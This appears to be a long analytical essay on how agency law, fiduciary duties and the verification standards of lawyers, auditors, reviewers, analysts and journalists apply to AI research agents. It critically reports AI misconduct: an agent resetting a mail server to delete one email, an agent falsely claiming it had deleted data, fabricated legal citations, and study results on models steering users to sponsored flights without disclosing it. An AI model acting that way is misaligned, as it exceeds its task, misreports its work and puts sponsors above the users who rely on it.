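Cheong and colleagues also argue that AI agents are too unreliable to meet the standard. An agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, and its worst errors can be far worse than a competent person's. They cite an agent that reset an entire mail server to delete one email. They argue that a duty of care is poorly suited to errors this severe and hard to predict.

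Unreliable agents often fall short of a standard, but that doesn't show that no standard applies. A court wouldn't excuse a broker because he was careful only on some days. Unreliability does matter to providers, who can't assume that an agent will check its sources every time because it did so in a demonstration. Cheong and colleagues draw their examples of unreliability mainly from negotiation, general benchmarks and the running of computer systems, and they accept that the evidence could look different within a year.

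Their more specific objection about disclosure is that an agent needs an accurate view of its own work to tell the principal what she would want to know. Models often express high confidence in wrong answers, and the reasoning they write out may not be how they reached the answer. They can also be wrong about what they have done. One agent assured a researcher that it had deleted some names from its memory. It had removed them from a stored file but could still read them in the text of the current session.

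For research, much of this problem has a simple remedy. The software around the model can record which pages it opened, so the provider doesn't have to rely on the model's own account. The provider can attach that record to the report, or check the report against it before the tenant sees it. This would catch a false statement that the agent had opened the lease, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had understood it.

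Confidence is harder to handle. Most of the studies on it that Cheong and colleagues cite date from 2022 to 2024, so newer models may do better, but the tenant would still find it difficult to judge a bare "95% sure." The agent can help her more by explaining the basis for its confidence: "The city updated this page three months ago, and I found no later change. The city office has not confirmed it."

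### Agency law as a specification

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, don't want to apply agency law directly to software either. They think the law was made for people, who respond to incentives and penalties, while AI agents are "fundamentally software". But they still find it useful as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", and look for ways to meet those goals through engineering.

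The law makes a human agent who exceeds their authority pay for the resulting loss. For software agents, Desai and Riedl would rely partly on APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. An online shop's API can refuse an order above a certain amount, whatever the agent tries to do. They also want developers to train models with the fiduciary duties of loyalty in mind, and find these duties missing from current computer science.

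This approach answers the objection that software can't be a legal agent. A provider can require its agent to open the lease without first deciding whether the agent is a legal person, because the rule is a good one for anyone doing the tenant's research. A company can also be liable for what its software does without treating the software as a legal agent. Desai and Riedl mention Air Canada, which was held responsible for its customer-service chatbot after the chatbot promised a passenger a price the airline didn't want to offer.

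Cheong and colleagues reach a similar idea but find it more difficult to apply. People take care partly because they could lose money or their reputation. An AI agent has neither, so its caution has to come from training and instructions, and the duty of care becomes a "design specification". A court can leave "diligence" vague and work out what it meant after something has gone wrong, but a provider has to decide beforehand what its agent should do for millions of requests it hasn't seen.

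Still, the provider doesn't have to foresee every request, because a language model can apply a general instruction, such as to check anything that could defeat the user's purpose, to a lease that nobody at the company has read. It will sometimes apply the instruction badly, as people do. The provider can add fixed rules for known failures, and software can enforce some of them, just as removing every option except answering made agents stop their useless searches. For example, software could block the agent from citing a page it hasn't opened, or from answering the tenant before it has opened her lease. The agent could still miss the clause on page 14 if it reads the lease poorly.

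## Fiduciary duties and research in the user's interest

A legal agent is one kind of *fiduciary*, a person who must put someone else's interests first when working for them. Trustees, guardians, lawyers and company directors are fiduciaries too. In 2026, several writers proposed treating the companies behind AI agents as fiduciaries. Their proposals matter to the tenant because some fiduciary duties don't depend on agency law, which probably doesn't cover her research agent.

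Sitkoff (2014), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, traces all fiduciary relationships to the difficulty of handing someone a task that calls for judgment when you can't easily see how well they do it. Results are a poor guide. If a house doesn't sell, the estate agent may have been lazy, the owner may have asked too much, or the market may have slumped. Commission solves only part of the problem. An estate agent on 5% has no reason to do $100 of extra work to raise the price by $1,000, because the agent would get only $50. Fiduciary law leaves the agent free to act, then lets the owner challenge what the agent did.

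### Fiduciaries by status and by the facts

Some people are fiduciaries because of their position. A trustee owes fiduciary duties as soon as she becomes a trustee, even if the beneficiaries don't trust her. In other relationships, a court looks at what happened between the two people to decide whether one owed the other fiduciary duties.

Sitkoff's example is *Burdett v. Miller* (1992), a federal appeals decision by Judge Posner. Investment advisers weren't automatically fiduciaries, but the court decided that the adviser in this case was. He had presented himself as expert and trustworthy, and his client had trusted him and couldn't monitor how he used his expertise.

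Trust alone doesn't create a fiduciary relationship. According to a comment in the Restatement of Agency, which Sitkoff quotes, one party must have trusted the other "consistently with the other's invitation". The blogger who wrote about short-stay letting doesn't become the tenant's fiduciary just because she believes him. A company that advertises an expert research agent and asks to see her lease has come much closer to inviting her trust.

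### Strict loyalty and ordinary care

The duty of *loyalty* requires a fiduciary to act in the client's best interests and to avoid conflicts of interest unless the client agrees to them. Suppose a human adviser secretly takes $300 from the short-stay site for steering the tenant towards it. The duty is strict, so a court can make him hand over the money even if the letting goes well and she loses nothing. Sitkoff explains that this rule gives him a reason to tell her about the payment beforehand.

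A fiduciary's duty of care requires only what a reasonable or prudent person would do in similar circumstances, much like § 8.08 of the Restatement. Calling an AI provider a fiduciary would therefore not oblige its agent to open a tenth source when nine are enough. People often assume that fiduciaries must take the greatest possible care, and judges' language may have encouraged this. In *Meinhard v. Salmon* (1928), Judge Cardozo held fiduciaries to "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive", but he was writing about loyalty.

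### What prudence asks of research

Trust lawyers call the duty of care *prudence*, and the prudent investor rule applies it to a trustee's investments. Suppose a trustee is considering buying a flat to let on a short-stay site. Before spending the beneficiaries' money, a prudent trustee would find out whether the city and the building allow short lets.

Courts and legislatures have added more specific duties, so beneficiaries do not have to argue each time over what prudence means. Trustees must keep adequate records and tell beneficiaries in advance about significant or unusual transactions. A research agent's log could serve the same purpose as a trustee's records.

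An investment adviser has to look into both the investment and the client. An adviser might study a fund for a week and still give bad advice because he never asked whether the client would need her money next year. The tenant's agent would make the same mistake if it studied the city's rule but not the lease.

Sitkoff attributes company directors' greater leeway partly to how easily shareholders can leave compared with trust beneficiaries. A shareholder in a listed company can sell her shares, while the beneficiary of a family trust is often stuck with the trustee. The tenant can switch AI providers at any time, but that helps her little if she discovers the mistake after signing a two-year lease.

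Even with more room for error, a director who knows of a duty to act and deliberately ignores it can be personally liable under Delaware law.

### Whether developers already meet the test

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that the developers of many AI assistants are fiduciaries on the facts. The argument has five steps:

1. Developers continually make decisions that affect users' central interests, such as their judgment, time and mental health. They choose how an assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes.
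2. Users can't protect themselves against bad decisions, because they can't see the training data, the tests or the monitoring.
3. Over weeks and months, users confide in the assistant and come to rely on it.
4. Developers invite this reliance by building an assistant that presents itself as working for the user. This amounts to an undertaking to act in her interest, even if the terms of service deny it.
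5. A relationship with these features is fiduciary, so the developer owes the user loyalty, care, good faith and candour.

Lange's argument depends mostly on the undertaking. Employers also make decisions that matter greatly to their workers, but they aren't their workers' fiduciaries. Lange argues that a developer differs because it has undertaken to act for the user. This is also the easiest step to dispute, since a court would have to infer that promise from the product's design despite a disclaimer in the small print.

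The tenant might not qualify anyway, because Lange limits the argument to extended use and thinks a tool built for single sessions invites less reliance. A general assistant she had used for months and given many personal details would meet the test, but a research tool she first opened on Wednesday might not, even though she would be trusting it with the same $12,000. Length of use makes sense as a test for AI companions, which Lange discusses in detail, but it fits research badly. The client in *Burdett* had a claim because the adviser professed an expertise that the client couldn't monitor, and both conditions can be met when a user asks a single question.

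Lange's account of care is more useful. It requires a fiduciary to acquire the knowledge she needs to judge well, and she is in breach if she could have found something out and didn't, even if her decision turns out well. Lange applies this to the company as a whole. One user can't tell whether her agent routinely cites pages it hasn't opened, but the provider can check thousands of runs. On Lange's view, a provider that never runs such checks is already in breach of its duty.

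*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the way companies design conversational agents. It argues that a company that makes its agent seem attentive, understanding or competent to advise should accept an adviser's responsibilities, which Erickson calls *fiduciary design*. For example, if payday lenders had funded a platform, its agent would have to disclose this to anyone asking about small-business loans. Agents would also have to admit uncertainty and tell users when they were mistaken, even if those users then used them less. Honest mistakes would not breach the duty.

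Erickson answers the objection that a tool can't owe anyone a duty by placing the duty on the companies, and points out that AI gives advice, unlike a tool such as a hammer. Erickson also rejects the objection that the duty would be impractical, because law firms and medical offices could have said the same, yet they manage to meet their duties. The comparison is limited, because a law firm can turn clients away when it is too busy to serve them properly, while an AI provider answers millions of requests that no employee reads.

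For research agents, claimed competence is a better basis for the duty than human-like design. If the duty rested mainly on human-like design, a provider could owe less by making its agent less human-like. A dry report with forty citations may also well persuade the tenant more than a friendly chat.

### Many users, small print and shareholders

A lawyer can refuse to act for both sides of a dispute, but an AI provider may be serving a tenant and her landlord on the same afternoon. It can usually be loyal to both by giving each an accurate account of the lease. Loyalty is harder when users compete, for instance when two of them ask an agent to find a flat and only one suitable flat is free. Lange leaves such conflicts to later work. Trust law offers a starting point in the duty of impartiality, which applies when a trustee has several beneficiaries with different interests. That duty would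 at least rule out secretly withholding the listing from one of the two users.

Sitkoff explains that a fiduciary must deal fairly with a client even after the client has given informed consent to a conflict of interest. Under that rule, a warning about conflicts, which providers might prefer to rely on, would not be enough. Some protections also apply no matter what the governing document says. In *McNeil v. McNeil* (2002), the Delaware Supreme Court reviewed trustees' decisions even though the trust document barred courts from doing so.

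General warnings also lose their effect. Lange notes that users forget what they read at sign-up, or assume that the answer they are reading is an exception. Even a notice beside each recommendation, such as "We earn a commission from this site", wouldn't tell the tenant what the agent had left out because of the commission.

The best-known objection comes from an earlier debate over law professor Jack Balkin's proposal to treat companies such as Facebook and Google as "information fiduciaries" for the people whose data they hold. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) doubted that this would work. In a summary of their argument, they point out that Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders.

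Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that the two duties don't conflict in law. Directors must run a company within its legal obligations, and Delaware law doesn't let them breach those obligations for profit. Financial firms have operated under similar arrangements, and Tuch finds no sign that the firms or the courts have encountered the supposed conflict.

Tuch seems right about the law, but his reply works only where the law imposes a duty to users. If the duty is only moral, or a line in a provider's guidelines, directors have no legal obligation to cite when loyalty to users would reduce profits. Khan and Pozen also argue that a company whose only paying customers are advertisers has little economic reason to put its users first. Tuch answers, correctly, that fiduciary duties exist to counter such temptation, but the economic argument survives because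 a duty is hardest to enforce when the temptation is strong and nobody can see the breach. Their argument is weaker against a provider funded by subscriptions.

They also argue that doctors and lawyers give each client an individual judgment, while Facebook supplies access to a communications network. This point hardly applies to research agents, because an agent that reads the tenant's lease and answers her question is doing something much closer to a lawyer's work.

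### What loyalty adds to diligence

Thorough research can still serve a sponsor. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how readily language models favour sponsors. They had 23 models play a flight-booking assistant whose instructions encouraged it to favour certain airlines but didn't require it to. The user asked for a recommendation, and the model saw a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, and picked the sponsors at random in each trial.

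Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. On average, models recommended it in 64% of trials when the user seemed well off and 49% when she seemed poor.

In another test, the user asked to book a flight with a specific airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight anyway. When they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and left out the price 21% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, so checking the answers for factual errors would not have caught these omissions.

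| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Brought up a sponsored flight without disclosing the sponsorship (share of the times it brought one up) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% |

The ranges cover different reasoning settings and types of user. Of these four models, Claude recommended the expensive flight least often, but it was also the least likely to disclose the sponsorship when it mentioned such a flight. A provider that tested only recommendations would have missed the difference in disclosure.

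Instructions to be loyal didn't always work either. Most models shifted towards the customer when told to consider only her interests, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often did the opposite, recommending the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

The researchers also had models advise a user in serious financial trouble, with instructions to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted the lenders in at most 1% of trials, while each of the other models in this test did so in more than 60%. All the models had the same instructions, so a model can evidently decline to pass on a harmful promotion.

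Newer models may behave differently, but Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in *Just Ask for a Table* when they repeated the experiments on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI models.

This is encouraging for anyone who knows to ask, but a table can compare only the options the agent has found. In these experiments, the model was given both flights. A research agent chooses what to read, so a sponsor can influence its work much earlier, before it compares anything. If the short-stay site paid the tenant's provider, the agent might open twelve upbeat guides for new hosts and never reach the city's page. Its log would show twelve pages opened and read, and its table would look neutral.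 Loyalty must therefore apply to the choice of sources as well as the final recommendation.

Loyalty can also be at stake when no sponsor is involved. Lange discusses developers who train assistants on users' satisfaction ratings, which measure users' interests imperfectly. Relying on these ratings is at first a question of competence, but it becomes disloyal if the developer knows they are misleading and doesn't fix the problem because doing so would reduce engagement. The same reasoning applies when an agent skimps on research. A provider is careless if it hasn't noticed its agent citing pages without opening them. If it has noticed and lets this continue to save a few cents per report, it is putting its own interests ahead of the user's.

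### A duty of loyalty by statute

In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) want the US Congress to create a duty of loyalty for the companies that develop and deploy AI agents. They doubt that courts will impose this duty through agency law, because agency requires the principal to control the agent directly. Lange's argument doesn't require direct control because it bases the duty on trust and reliance, but users would have to wait for a court to accept it.

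The brief sets out four obligations for companies. They would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent's decisions, such as referral fees. They couldn't let the agent steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm users' interests. They would need informed consent to use data from the agent's work for anything beyond the user's instructions. They would also need the user's approval before the agent takes certain high-stakes actions.

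Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure alone wouldn't be enough, because it works only if people have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to switch to. People who use an agent may never see the options it passed over. The brief doesn't rely on private lawsuits either, because a user who can't see that an agent steered her won't sue, and her loss is usually small. The brief therefore also recommends that companies report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

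The proposed duty would apply only when an agent acts with authority that a user has delegated, and only within that task. It is modeled on a 1974 law on employee benefits, which makes companies fiduciaries only to the extent that they perform certain functions. Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with sectors that are already regulated, such as healthcare and finance, where companies have long balanced duties to patients or clients against duties to shareholders.

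The tenant would have to wait for a law that covered housing. Even then, an agent that read only the blog and not her lease could meet all four obligations, as long as no commercial interest influenced that choice.

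## Research duties of lawyers, reviewers, auditors and intelligence analysts

A loyal agent still has to know which documents to open and when it has opened enough. Fiduciary law mostly leaves this to prudence. Lawyers, auditors, intelligence analysts and researchers who write systematic reviews of medical studies have written more detailed rules.

### What lawyers must look up

Most US states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 1.1 requires competence, which includes the thoroughness and preparation a case reasonably needs, and Rule 1.3 requires reasonable diligence and promptness. Neither rule lists sources to search. According to the official comment, which appears in North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.1 Competence*, the necessary preparation depends partly on "what is at stake", much as Hand's formula would suggest. A lawyer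 and client can also agree to limit the lawyer's responsibilities.

The best-known American case on legal research is *Smith v. Lewis* (Mosk, 1975). In a 1967 divorce, Rosemary Smith's lawyer didn't claim a share of her husband's military pension. She sued the lawyer, and a jury awarded her $100,000. He argued that the law had been unsettled, but the California Supreme Court upheld the award. It held that a lawyer must do reasonable research on an unsettled question and then make an informed choice, though he need not guess correctly how the question will turn out. Smith's lawyer could easily have found that spouses share pension benefits, because *The California Family Lawyer*, a handbook he admitted he generally knew, said so.

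So a lawyer may stop researching once he knows enough to make an informed judgment. A California appeal court read the case this way in *Davis v. Damrell* (1981), where a client complained that her lawyer hadn't told her the law was unsettled. The court sided with the lawyer because he had made such a judgment. An AI agent should probably go further and tell the user when the law is unclear, since that takes only a sentence.

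This is a conduct standard, and it can produce odd results. In *Aloy v. Mash* (1985), another lawyer had failed to claim a military pension in a divorce, and his advice later proved correct. The California Supreme Court still let the client's claim proceed. Justice Reynoso dissented, saying he knew of no other case suggesting that a lawyer could be liable for correct advice, although he accepted that the result followed from *Smith*. His concern is about who should pay damages, which a provider can set aside when deciding how its agent should work.

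Lawyers also owe a duty to the court. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

### Citing cases that don't exist

Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, applied Rule 11 to two New York lawyers whose client said he was injured on a flight. One lawyer, who normally worked in state courts, used ChatGPT to research an international air-travel treaty, and it invented several cases. His colleague reviewed the filing for style and signed it without reading any of the cases it cited.

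The airline's lawyers then reported that they couldn't find seven of the decisions, but neither man withdrew the citations. The lawyer who had done the research had looked for one of the cases himself without finding it. He had also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was.

Castel wrote that sloppy research would only have been unreasonable, but that signing the filing without any inquiry was bad faith, and so was keeping quiet about a case that couldn't be found. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He added that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after the airline raised it.

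In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025), England's High Court dealt with two similar cases together. In the first, a barrister had argued that a London council had to house a homeless man while it reviewed his case. She cited five decisions that don't exist and wrote that a statute required the council to house him, when it only allows the council to do so. She denied using AI, and the court never established where the fake cases came from. A judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. The court referred her and the centre's solicitor to their regulators. It found enough evidence to start contempt proceedings against the barrister but decided not to, partly because she was very junior and her training and supervision were in question.

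The other case was an £89.4 million claim against a bank. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that don't exist, and many of the rest didn't support the point they were cited for or contain the words quoted. The client had done the research himself, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. Sharp found it extraordinary that the solicitor had depended on his client for legal research, and referred the solicitor to his regulator too.

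Lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before they advise a client or address a court. Sharp's examples of such sources include the government's database of legislation and the National Archives' collection of judgments. The duty is the same when a lawyer relies on a trainee's work or an internet search. A tax tribunal had suggested that users could reduce the danger by asking the AI not to answer when it was unsure, but Sharp doubted this would help much.

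Legal rules contain little about keeping a record of research, and courts tend to ask for one only after something has gone wrong, when it may no longer exist. One barrister couldn't show the court where her cases had come from because she had deleted her list of them after a senior colleague advised her to stop using it. A research agent's log avoids this problem if the provider keeps it.

### When an AI did the research

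Invented cases are easy to catch because a search for the name finds nothing. But according to Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. The brief in *Fletcher* had 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The federal appeals court also found the lawyer's answers about the brief misleading, and fined her $2,500.

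In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer drafted his briefs with CoCounsel, an AI tool from the publisher of the Westlaw legal database, and then spent six hours working on the first draft. The authorities he cited were all real, but three of the quotations were not. The main brief also said that the court had reversed a sentencing increase in an earlier case, when the court had upheld it. Checking only that the cases existed would not have caught these errors. The court refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal, removed him and sent its opinion to the officials who handle discipline. It held that lawyers must verify both citations and propositions, whatever tools they use.

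*Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) applies the same principle to a former government lawyer, who was responsible for the authorities in his brief "regardless of how they came to appear" there. Courts haven't needed new rules to reach this result. Before deciding *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but decided against it because lawyers' existing duties already covered this.

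The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) is more flexible, making the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has an AI summarise a large set of contracts might not have to read them all if she has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set and found them accurate. Courts are stricter about citations. In July 2026 a California appeal court held that lawyers must personally verify all their legal authorities and can't delegate the job, according to the Daily Journal's *Another attorney sanctioned for failing to check AI-generated work* (2026).

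A program that opened each cited case and searched for the quoted words would have caught all three false quotations in *Farris*. Asking another AI model whether a brief looks right is a much weaker check. *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* (Mixon, 2025) describes a lawyer who improved his brief with ChatGPT and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok. The brief still had 21 fabricated citations. Mixon concludes that AI cannot verify AI, which goes too far if it means that software can't check a citation at all.

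All these rulings make the person who used the AI do the checking. The tenant is more like a client than a lawyer, and applying the rulings directly to her would make her verify her agent's report on the city's website, which is the work she handed over. Her agent can instead do the check the rulings require by opening the authority, confirming that it is still in force and seeing whether it supports the sentence that cites it. A user who is a lawyer will still have to check the citations herself, but the agent can help by linking to the exact passage.

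When a researcher doesn't check a source, someone else often has to. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than 220 AI-related cases in the federal courts in the first three months of 2026. In one of them, *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the judges had to verify every citation themselves.

### Systematic reviews

A systematic review tries to find every study that bears on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and work out what they show together. Reviewers write a protocol before they start, because if they chose studies as they went along, they could easily favour the ones that agreed with them. The protocol states the question, the databases they will search and the rules for including a study, such as which patients it must cover and whether it must be a randomised trial. They can change the protocol later, but they must report and explain the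 change.

Systematic reviewers search several databases, and often clinical trial registers, because a trial with a disappointing result may never reach a journal. Under the handbook of Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews, at least two people independently decide whether each study meets the review's rules for inclusion. They settle disagreements by discussion or ask a third person.

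In a randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues (2020), a single reader screening summaries of studies missed 13% of the relevant ones, while a pair missed about 3%. If the two readers' mistakes had been unrelated, a pair would have missed only about 1.7% (13% of 13%), so some studies are probably hard for everyone to recognise. Two runs of the same AI model could share even more of their mistakes, so a provider shouldn't assume that a second run will catch most of what the first one missed.

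Systematic reviewers report their work using PRISMA, a checklist whose 2020 version has 27 items. They give the full search terms for every database and the date they last searched it. A flow diagram shows how many records they found, how many they excluded and why. PRISMA only covers reporting, so reviewers can fully report a poor search, but readers can then see that it was poor.

The reviewers may stop only when they have finished the planned search and screened everything it found, even if the answer seemed obvious after the first ten studies, because the protocol is meant to take that decision away from them. This is very different from weighing whether each step is worth the effort, and it takes a lot of work. Borah and colleagues (2017) looked at 195 registered reviews and found that they took an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication, with about five authors each. That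 much work can be worthwhile when thousands of doctors will rely on the result for years.

### Audits

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatements, meaning errors big enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Because nobody could check every payment a large company makes, the International Standards on Auditing require *reasonable assurance*, a high level of confidence short of certainty.

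To reach it, the auditor needs sufficient appropriate evidence, which means enough evidence that is relevant and reliable. More evidence may not make up for bad evidence. The standards generally rank evidence from independent outsiders above a company's own records, documents above spoken assurances, and originals above copies. An auditor who wants to confirm a bank balance can write to the bank instead of accepting a printout from the finance department.

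The auditor must also show *professional scepticism*, a questioning attitude that neither assumes managers are dishonest nor takes their honesty for granted. In practice this means noticing when pieces of evidence conflict and finding out why. The tenant's agent would need some of this scepticism when the city's page contradicted the blog.

Auditors decide how much testing to do with a simple model:

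audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance of approving accounts that are materially wrong. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests will miss an error if there is one. Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. If there is a 50% chance that the accounts contain a material error, the tests can miss it at most 10% of the time. If the chance is only 20%, they can miss it up to 25% of the time, so the auditor can do less work. Many auditors use ratings such as "high" and "low" instead of percentages, but the reasoning is the same.

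Auditors keep their work manageable by sampling. If an auditor picks 59 invoices at random and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the invoices are wrong, because an error rate of 5% or more would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048). A provider could apply the same arithmetic to its agent's reports. Sampling works much less well for finding one rare but disastrous item.

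An auditor's working papers have to let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job understand what she did, what she found and how she reached her conclusions. The standards also don't let her skip a procedure that has no alternative just because it is difficult, slow or expensive. If she can't get the evidence, she has to qualify her opinion or decline to give one. An agent that can't open the tenant's lease is in a similar position and shouldn't give the tenant an unqualified yes.

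### Intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts often can't check the original source, because the government they are writing about has hidden it. Their rules therefore mainly require them to explain how reliable the available evidence is. In the United States, these rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which dates from 2007 and was substantially revised in 2015.

The directive tells analysts to base their work on all available sources and to point out important gaps. They must describe the quality of their sources, which can include the information's age, whether it is still current, and what access or motives the source had. They must separate information from their own assumptions and judgments, and consider other explanations where the uncertainty is significant. For the tenant, one sentence describing the source this way would be enough: "The blog post is two years old,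 and the city changed its rule three months ago."

The directive also standardises words for likelihood. Analysts had known for decades that readers interpret these words differently. In a 1951 intelligence estimate, American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Under the directive, "likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. In the earlier estimates for the city's rule, an answer had an 80% chance of being right if it was based on the blog and a 96% chance if it was based on the city's page. The agent could call the second answer "almost certain", but it should also give the number, since the tenant won't know the directive's definitions.

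Confidence is separate from likelihood and depends on how good the evidence is. An analyst might be highly confident that an event has an even chance of happening, or might make the same estimate with almost no evidence. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

An analyst has to stop researching in time for the reader to use the work. For example, a tenant who signs a lease on Friday can't use a report that arrives on Saturday, even a perfect one. Analysts also may not avoid hard judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong, which rules out answers too hedged to commit to anything. Part of the burden of these rules falls on the reader, who has more qualifications to get through.

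### What the tenant would pay for

All four professions prefer evidence close to the fact over someone else's summary of it, and they expect the researcher to be able to account for the work afterwards. Their costs differ enormously, though, and the tenant wouldn't want most of their procedures in full.

An agent that has read the city's page and the ordinance still has, by the earlier estimates, a 3% chance of being wrong about the city's rule, which is an expected loss of $360. Further research, even by a perfect method, can't be worth more than that to her. At $40 an hour, $360 buys nine hours of human work, while a systematic review takes months.

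| Professional method | What it would mean for the tenant | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|
| Check each citation against an authoritative source | Open the city's page and the ordinance, and confirm that they support the report | Yes |
| Research unsettled law | Search for court decisions on short-stay letting | Only if the ordinance leaves her case unclear |
| Protocol and exhaustive search | Find and screen everything written about the rule | No |
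| Two independent readers | Have a second program read the lease | Yes |
| Sampling | Read some pages of the lease | No, read them all |
| Confirmation from outside | Write to the city office | Yes, but don't wait past Friday |
| Describe sources and likelihood | Add a line on each main source and how sure the answer is | Yes |

A second reader is cheap when it is a program. If one lease in four forbids subletting, as before, and the agent overlooks such a clause once in 50 readings, the expected loss is $60. A second reading that caught half of these mistakes would save $30 on average, cost a few cents and make the report no longer. Double-checking hundreds of search results would be much harder to justify, because most of them hardly matter.

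Sampling works for an auditor, who can tolerate a few bad invoices among thousands, but it fails for a lease, where a single clause can cost the tenant $12,000. If the ban is on one page of a 20-page lease and the agent reads five pages at random, it will miss the ban three times out of four.

### Borrowing the methods without the licence

A fair objection is that these duties come with professional status. A lawyer passes exams to get a licence, which she can lose, and her clients usually pay for the hours she spends on research. An AI agent has no licence, and its user may pay nothing, so it may seem odd to hold it to the same duties.

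Many of these duties don't depend on holding a licence. Systematic reviewers don't need one, and journals and research organisations enforce the standards for their reviews. Intelligence analysts follow ICD 203 because their employer requires it, and an AI agent is in a similar position under its provider's guidelines. Rule 11 also applies to people who represent themselves in court, so a litigant with no legal training must make a reasonable inquiry before signing a court filing.

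As in agency law, claiming expertise can raise a lawyer's duty, even without an official title. In *Duffey Law Office, S.C. v. Tank Transport, Inc*, Fine (1995) wrote that a labour lawyer had to meet an expert's standard because he had presented himself as an expert. At the time, Wisconsin didn't certify specialists and barred most lawyers from using the word "specialist". The lawyer was licensed to practise law, however, so the case only partly supports applying a lawyer's duties to an unlicensed program.

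A shortage of money isn't much of an excuse either. The law centre in *Ayinde* was an overstretched charity that routinely trusted barristers' citations without checking them. Sharp acknowledged its difficulties but suggested that they could make professional standards even more important.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) borrows from professional and other law without treating AI systems as human partners. It proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard to define the developer's duty of care. Most of the standard's requirements would be familiar to reviewers and auditors: agents should verify the limits they have been given, be open about what they know, check their work against the facts as they go, and keep logs that investigators can use.

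## Verification in journalism

Journalists don't need a licence either, and they often have only hours to check a story, so their work resembles a research agent's more than a systematic review does. Many American journalists look to the code of ethics of the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ). The society describes the code as a guide and notes that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, makes it legally unenforceable.

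### How journalists check a story

Under the code, journalists should verify information before releasing it and use original sources whenever possible. *The Elements of Journalism*, a Nieman Reports review of the book of the same name, gives an example. A few minutes before a live report, a correspondent asked a young assistant to find out when a defendant could get parole for an earlier offence. The assistant made some calls and proudly returned with an answer she attributed to the local newspaper. The correspondent sent her back to call court sources who knew the case directly.

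*The Essence of Journalism Is a Discipline of Verification*, by Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel, argues that people misunderstand what objectivity means in journalism. They explain that the idea originally called on journalists to test information by a consistent method because they were biased, and did not imply that they were free of bias. This idea is useful for AI agents too, because a provider can't easily prove that a model has no bias, but it can give the model a method for checking facts and see from the log whether the model followed it.

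Another excerpt, *Principle No. 3* in Nieman Reports, reduces verification to a few rules. Journalists should never add anything that wasn't there, never deceive the audience, be open about their methods and motives, rely on their own original reporting, and be humble about what they know. An agent breaks the first rule when it cites a real source but claims more than the source supports.

Often no original source is available, or the only one has a reason to lie. A journalist then looks for a second source who learned of the matter independently. If a story accuses someone of wrongdoing, the journalist also asks that person to respond. An older version of the SPJ code asks journalists to seek out the subjects of their stories "diligently" for this purpose. Giving the accused a chance to respond is fair and can catch mistakes, because they may know something that nobody else does.

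A journalist who still can't confirm the information may hold the story, or publish it and make clear who is making the claim. For documents that nobody can fully verify, the Ethics AdviceLine for Journalists suggests asking whether the parts that someone could check turned out to be true. The tenant's agent can test the blog the same way. If the blog gives the wrong registration fee, the agent has reason to doubt what it says about short stays.

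If a mistake gets through anyway, the SPJ code calls for a prompt and prominent correction.

### When two reports are one source

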